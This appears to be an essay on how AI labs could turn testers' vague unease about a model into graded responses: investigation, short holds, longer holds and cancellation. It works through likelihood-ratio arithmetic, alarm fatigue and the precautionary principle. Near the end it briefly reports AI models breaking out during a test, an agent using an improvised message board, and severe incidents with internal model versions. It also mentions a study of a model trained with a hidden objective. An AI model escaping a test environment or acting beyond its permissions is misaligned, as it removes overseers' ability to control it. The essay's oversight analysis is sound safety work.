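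Suppose one candidate model in 200 has a serious defect, so the probability of a defect is 0.5% before anyone raises a concern. A tester then raises a concern with a likelihood ratio of 25, about the same as for the Flemish doctors' gut feelings. (The 1-in-200 rate is invented, and nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for AI testers.) The odds of a defect rise from 1:199 to 25:199, a probability of about 11%.

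Suppose a short hold costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of catching a defect, if one exists, that would otherwise cause a loss of 50 units. The hold is worthwhile if the probability that the defect exists is above 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%, and the concern meets that standard. If cancelling the model costs 20 units and has the same chance of averting the loss, the probability must be above 80%, and the concern falls far short.

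*d* may be higher for cancelling, because a model that never launches can't hurt users even if nobody finds the fault. But even if cancelling were certain to avert the loss, it would still take a probability of 40% to justify it.

With a likelihood ratio of 3, close to that of the doctors in Riga, the same concern would raise the probability only to about 1.5%. That isn't enough for even the short hold. It could still be enough for someone to spend a day looking into the concern while preparations for the launch continue, since that costs very little:

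| Response | Cost | Chance of averting the loss | Probability of a defect needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day investigation, no delay | 0.05 | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| Short hold | 1 | 50% | 4% | 8 |
| Longer hold | 5 | 80% | 12.5% | 28 |
| Cancellation | 20 | 50% | 80% | 796 |

No lab knows these numbers precisely, but some conclusions stay the same even if the estimates are far off. At a probability of 11%, the short hold is worth it if the loss is at least 18 times the cost of the hold. Cancelling on the same evidence would make sense only if the loss were at least about 360 times that cost.

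The example also depends on how common defects are. If one model in 20 had a serious defect, the probability of a defect would be 5% before anyone said anything. That would already be above 4%, so the lab should then briefly hold every launch, whether or not a tester was worried.

Anthropic has adopted some waits of this kind. It introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting a model work as an agent more widely inside the company (IST, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). It is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Dario Amodei said that the delay of at least six weeks to the next Claude model was not a response to any specific incident or concern (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over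 safety concerns*). Where a lab already has such a wait, a tester's unease can help it decide what to examine during that time and whether to extend the wait.

### Steps a lab could adopt

Doctors can often order a test instead of treating a patient or doing nothing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds from a 1980 paper by Pauker and colleagues. Doctors do nothing if the probability of disease is below the test threshold, treat without testing if it is above the treatment threshold, and test if it is between the two.

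A lab could divide its responses in a similar way:

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | When it ends | Who must justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the concern | The person who is worried | None | When someone answers it in writing | Nobody |
| Assign an investigator | A safety manager on duty | A concern from anyone who has used the model | After one working day | The investigator, if they want a hold |
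| Short hold | The same manager, who must have no responsibility for the launch date | Two independent concerns, or one from a tester with a good record | After two working days | Whoever wants to keep holding |
| Longer hold | A senior safety group | A fault that others can reproduce, or a plausible account of the harm | The group reviews it every two weeks | Whoever wants to launch |
| Cancel or retrain | The company's leaders | Measurements that show a serious fault | It has no end date | Whoever wants to revive the model |

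The table describes evidence that people can see, such as two independent concerns, because managers would struggle to agree whether a probability was 3% or 5%. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out a similar problem in government, where disagreement over whether anyone has crossed a threshold for action can prevent a coordinated response. A lab would do the arithmetic when it wrote the rule and revise it as records accumulated.

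Recording a concern should take a minute or two. The tester could write "the tone feels wrong in long conversations" and name the model version. Some records already include such remarks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on casual reports about alignment from people who used the model in a pilot.

When the short hold ends, the launch goes ahead unless the investigator has found evidence of a problem. The people who object still have the burden of proof, so the hold disrupts little enough that it can be granted on a feeling.

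If the investigator finds nothing, the probability of a defect in the worked example falls from 11% to about 6%, because a search with a 50% chance of success would miss half of the real defects. This is still above the formula's 4% threshold, but a second hold would be worth it only if it had at least a one-in-three chance of catching a defect that the first one missed, and the investigator has probably tried the most promising ideas already. Anyone who wants more time should therefore have to say what new test they would run.

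In a longer hold, the burden of proof moves to the developers, because by then there is evidence that other people can check. OpenAI put the burden there when it paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). By then the company had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The pause had a clear exit condition, though OpenAI itself judged whether it had met it.

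Cancelling a model requires much stronger evidence, and OpenAI had such evidence when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers raised concerns during internal testing and that the model did poorly on alignment tests. OpenAI probably gave up a lot by cancelling it, since the launch was days or weeks away and the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

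### Turning unease into a hypothesis

The investigator's main job is to help the tester work out what is wrong, starting from the conversations that bothered them. If the tester points to a few replies, the investigator can change one thing at a time, such as the user's mood or the length of the conversation, and see which changes make the tester's unease go away.

For GPT-4o, this might have led the investigator to guess that the new version praised bad ideas. They could then have written 50 messages in which a user proposes something foolish, and decided in advance how big a difference between versions would matter. If the old version endorsed 10 of the ideas and the new one endorsed 25, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The lab would then have found a fault that others could reproduce, which is enough for a longer hold under the scheme above.

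It also helps to ask the tester what result would make them stop worrying. A tester who can't answer may still be right, but a negative result then won't settle the matter, so the investigator should rely more on whether a second tester independently notices the same thing.

### Records of whose concerns prove right

A lab needs records to learn which testers' concerns deserve a hold. For each candidate model, it should record who tested it, who was worried, what the investigator found and what happened after launch. Records of models that worried nobody matter as much as the others, because without them the lab can't work out how often a tester is uneasy about a sound model.

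Serious harm will be too rare for the lab to judge most testers by it. The lab could instead count how often an investigator confirmed a tester's concern that something had gone wrong with the model, much as the American reviewers checked whether patients were really deteriorating. This would show whether a tester notices real faults, but not which faults are dangerous.

Records can also make testers cautious. If they think a wrong concern will hurt their pay or promotion, they will report only what they are sure of, and the lab will lose the early, vague warnings that it set up the scheme to catch. The manager who decides on holds needs to see the records but doesn't need to share them with the people who decide on pay.

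### What remains untested

Labs have tried time-limited stops, but the publicly known ones began with a standing policy, a security incident or a worrying test result. No lab has published results from letting a tester's unexplained unease trigger a stop.

Labs' existing thresholds don't supply the probabilities the formula needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that these thresholds are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, and that a move towards probabilities is still emerging. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to make trade-offs in deployment decisions when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify. The formula doesn't solve that problem, so it is more useful for ranking responses by how much evidence they need than for calculating an exact threshold.

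A lab could try parts of the scheme with little disruption. For a year, it could record which launches the rules would have delayed, without delaying any. To estimate *d*, it could plant faults in models and see how often investigators find them within two days. In a similar exercise in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. But the teams knew there was something to find, so they may have searched harder than an investigator who expects another false alarm.

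### Testers who share a source

Two worried testers can justify a hold when one can't, but only if they reached their judgments separately. In the worked example, one tester's concern, with a likelihood ratio of 5, raises the probability of a defect to about 2.5%, which is too low to justify the short hold. A second tester's independent concern with the same ratio raises it to 11%, which is enough. If the second tester only repeats the first, the probability stays near 2.5%.

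It can be hard to spot when two testers' concerns have a common source. Both may have looked at the same strange conversation or heard a rumor that the training run went badly. Ten colleagues who join a Slack thread may add almost no evidence beyond what the person who started it provided.

Labs can reduce this problem by asking testers to record their impressions before they read anyone else's. When only one tester is worried, the investigator can give a second tester unlabeled samples without mentioning the concern. Testers who trained together may still share a blind spot or prejudice, so a lab should be cautious about multiplying their ratios.

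### Weak and strategic alarms

Making holds easy to get could make the concerns behind them less reliable. Suppose careful testers are uneasy about 50% of defective models and 2% of sound ones, a ratio of 25. Then other people start raising alarms about a random tenth of all models, some out of general anxiety and some to delay a rival team. Now 55% of defective models and about 12% of sound ones raise an alarm. The ratio falls to less than 5 and the probability of a defect after an alarm falls to 2.3%, so the short hold is no longer worth it.

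The lab can avoid much of this damage by keeping each person's record separate. It could also give each tester a few automatic holds a year and return any that uncover a real fault, much as tennis players have kept their line-call challenges when they were right. A tester with no holds left may be the first to notice a dangerous fault, so the lab should limit only the holds and still investigate every concern.

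Managers can also cite safety for strategic reasons. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported that some people online wondered whether labs would start using safety to explain away disappointing training runs. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell. A record of the concern written before the pause would make such an excuse harder to invent.

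### Justified alarms that look false

Even an honest scheme will produce many holds that find nothing. If the probability of a defect is 11% and a short hold has a 50% chance of catching it, about one hold in 18 finds a defect. Those 18 holds cost 18 units and avert a loss of 50 on average, so they are well worth it for the lab. But after a dozen holds that find nothing, a manager may doubt that.

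Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), apply the weather forecasters' formula to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers lose $60 worth of work by spending an hour chasing a wolf, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in all. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of the alarms could then be false and the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

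Roulston and Smith then ask what forecasters should do if people obey fewer warnings when more of them are false. In their simplest model, the share of people who obey equals the probability threshold at which forecasters issue a warning, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If acting costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is about 58% instead of nearly zero. Britain's severe weather service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings.

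This seems to be only weak support for telling testers to wait until they are fairly sure. Roulston and Smith found that a higher threshold helped much less when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, cutting expected costs by less than 5%. Serious AI defects are probably rare too, and testers would seldom be 60% sure of one. Roulston and Smith also acknowledge that the real relationship between false alarms and obedience is poorly understood.

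Alarm fatigue can become severe in hospitals. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites research in which only 10–20% of clinical alarms needed intervention. It describes how staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day come to assume that the next one is harmless, without consciously deciding to ignore it. In one study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led people to silence or ignore alarms.

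Hospital alarms come from machines and can sound hundreds of times a day, while a lab with a few launches a year would never have that many holds. Frequency may matter more than the proportion of false alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* lists the number of false alarms, poorly designed systems, and confusion about what triggered an alarm among the causes. A lab should worry more about alarm fatigue during training and testing, when automated monitors can produce many alerts. For launches, it can make the short hold automatic, so that the hold doesn't depend on whether a tired manager believes another warning.

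### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle permits action against a possible danger before scientists have established how great it is. In European law, it has some features of a graded response. Article 7 of the *General Food Law*, in the version that applies in Great Britain, allows provisional measures when an assessment finds possible harm to health but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and they last while scientists gather the information for a fuller assessment.

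The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 add that precautionary measures may make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. The measures can be severe, and EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that authorities may stop distribution of a product that is likely to be hazardous or order it withdrawn from the market.

However, the principle doesn't apply to every worry. According to *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019), the Commission requires "reasonable grounds for concern" and a plausible risk. A regulator would usually have a possible harm in mind, but GPT-4o's testers couldn't name one. The case for a hold in a lab therefore rests on the tester's record of noticing faults, which could be a reasonable ground for concern if the lab has kept that record.

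*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers a version of the precautionary principle that requires precautions once the probability that an AI is sentient passes some threshold. It argues that people who can't say with confidence which side of the threshold an AI is on can't be confident in applying the principle either. The formula has the same weakness, even with an estimated likelihood ratio. But a mistake about a two-day hold is easy to correct, so a lab needs less confidence in its estimate to impose one than to cancel a model. The paper similarly notes that the principle requires only relatively undemanding precautions.

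### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The formula gives absurd results if *L* is large enough. Suppose someone says that a model might cause human extinction, and the lab values that loss at a billion units. A probability of one in 500 million would then justify the short hold, and one in 25 million would justify cancellation. Nobody could show that any powerful model was safer than that, so the lab would have to cancel all of them.

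Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates this problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely he thinks repayment is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning, and a lab has to make decisions before they settle it.

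One partial answer is that delaying and not delaying both carry tiny probabilities of vast harm. A delay might let a less careful company build a dangerous system first, or postpone a tool that would have helped prevent a catastrophe. If nobody can say which probability is larger, neither gives much reason to act.

A lab can answer better by asking how much the concern changes the probability. If someone warns of extinction before every launch, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability, however large *L* is. If the risk was already too high, the lab needed a general limit on powerful models before anyone complained about this one.

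That still leaves the tester with a good record who feels uneasy about one model and adds that it might kill everyone. A lab could cap the loss it uses in the formula, perhaps at the worst harm a similar product has caused, and require anyone who wants to exceed the cap to describe how the greater harm would happen. This stops a frightening but unsupported claim from overriding everything else, while a good tester's concern can still justify a short hold.

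The cap is a practical compromise, but it is flawed because the first catastrophe of a new kind will always be worse than anything before it. A lab that takes such dangers seriously should handle them with precautions that apply to every powerful model, including those nobody is worried about.

### A lab in a race

A company racing its competitors may face a much larger *C*. If a short hold costs 5 units because customers are about to choose a rival's product, the company needs a probability of 20% instead of 4% to justify the hold, so the 11% in the worked example is no longer enough.

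The company may also count too little of *L*. Suppose it would bear only 10 of the 50 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, while users and other people bore the rest. For the company, the hold again needs 20%, even with no race. A lab that ignores harm to outsiders will overrule many concerns it ought to act on, and its arithmetic will look sound. Liability or regulation could correct this by making the company pay for more of the harm.

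Slowing down could hurt a lab less if its rivals did the same. Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. A month earlier, when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

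A delay doesn't always cost as much as managers fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may react differently to a company that misses a launch because a tester felt uneasy. But if Anthropic can delay a release for six weeks without a specific concern, it is hard to argue that a lab in its position can't wait two days when someone raises one.

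A race therefore strengthens the case against long holds more than the case against short ones. A race also makes it more important for the lab to decide in advance how much a hold would set it back, because a manager who estimates this just before a launch will be tempted to exaggerate.

### Harm before a launch

A rule that applies only to launches would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test. It also would not have covered much of the worst behavior Anthropic saw in Claude Mythos Preview. According to IST, Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier, internal versions.

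Some companies' policies have a gap here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Amazon repeatedly promised not to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but did not commit to pausing development. It was also unclear whether the promise covered internal use.

A lab should therefore apply the steps whenever a model is about to get more freedom, such as when it first uses tools in training or more employees start using it as an agent. The same formula applies with different numbers. If pausing a test for an hour costs 0.01 units and has a 10% chance of averting a loss of 50 if the concern is right, the concern needs only a 0.2% probability of being right to justify the pause, so even a weak one would be enough. Pausing a large training run costs more because expensive computers sit idle, but engineers can usually save the run and restart it from the same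 point.

In some ways an early concern is easier to act on than one raised just before a launch, because nobody has announced a date and no customers are waiting. When a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May 2026, the team could have justified an hour's pause and a day of an investigator's time without predicting a break-in. The investigator could have asked which other agents were using the board and told the people running the next tests that it existed.
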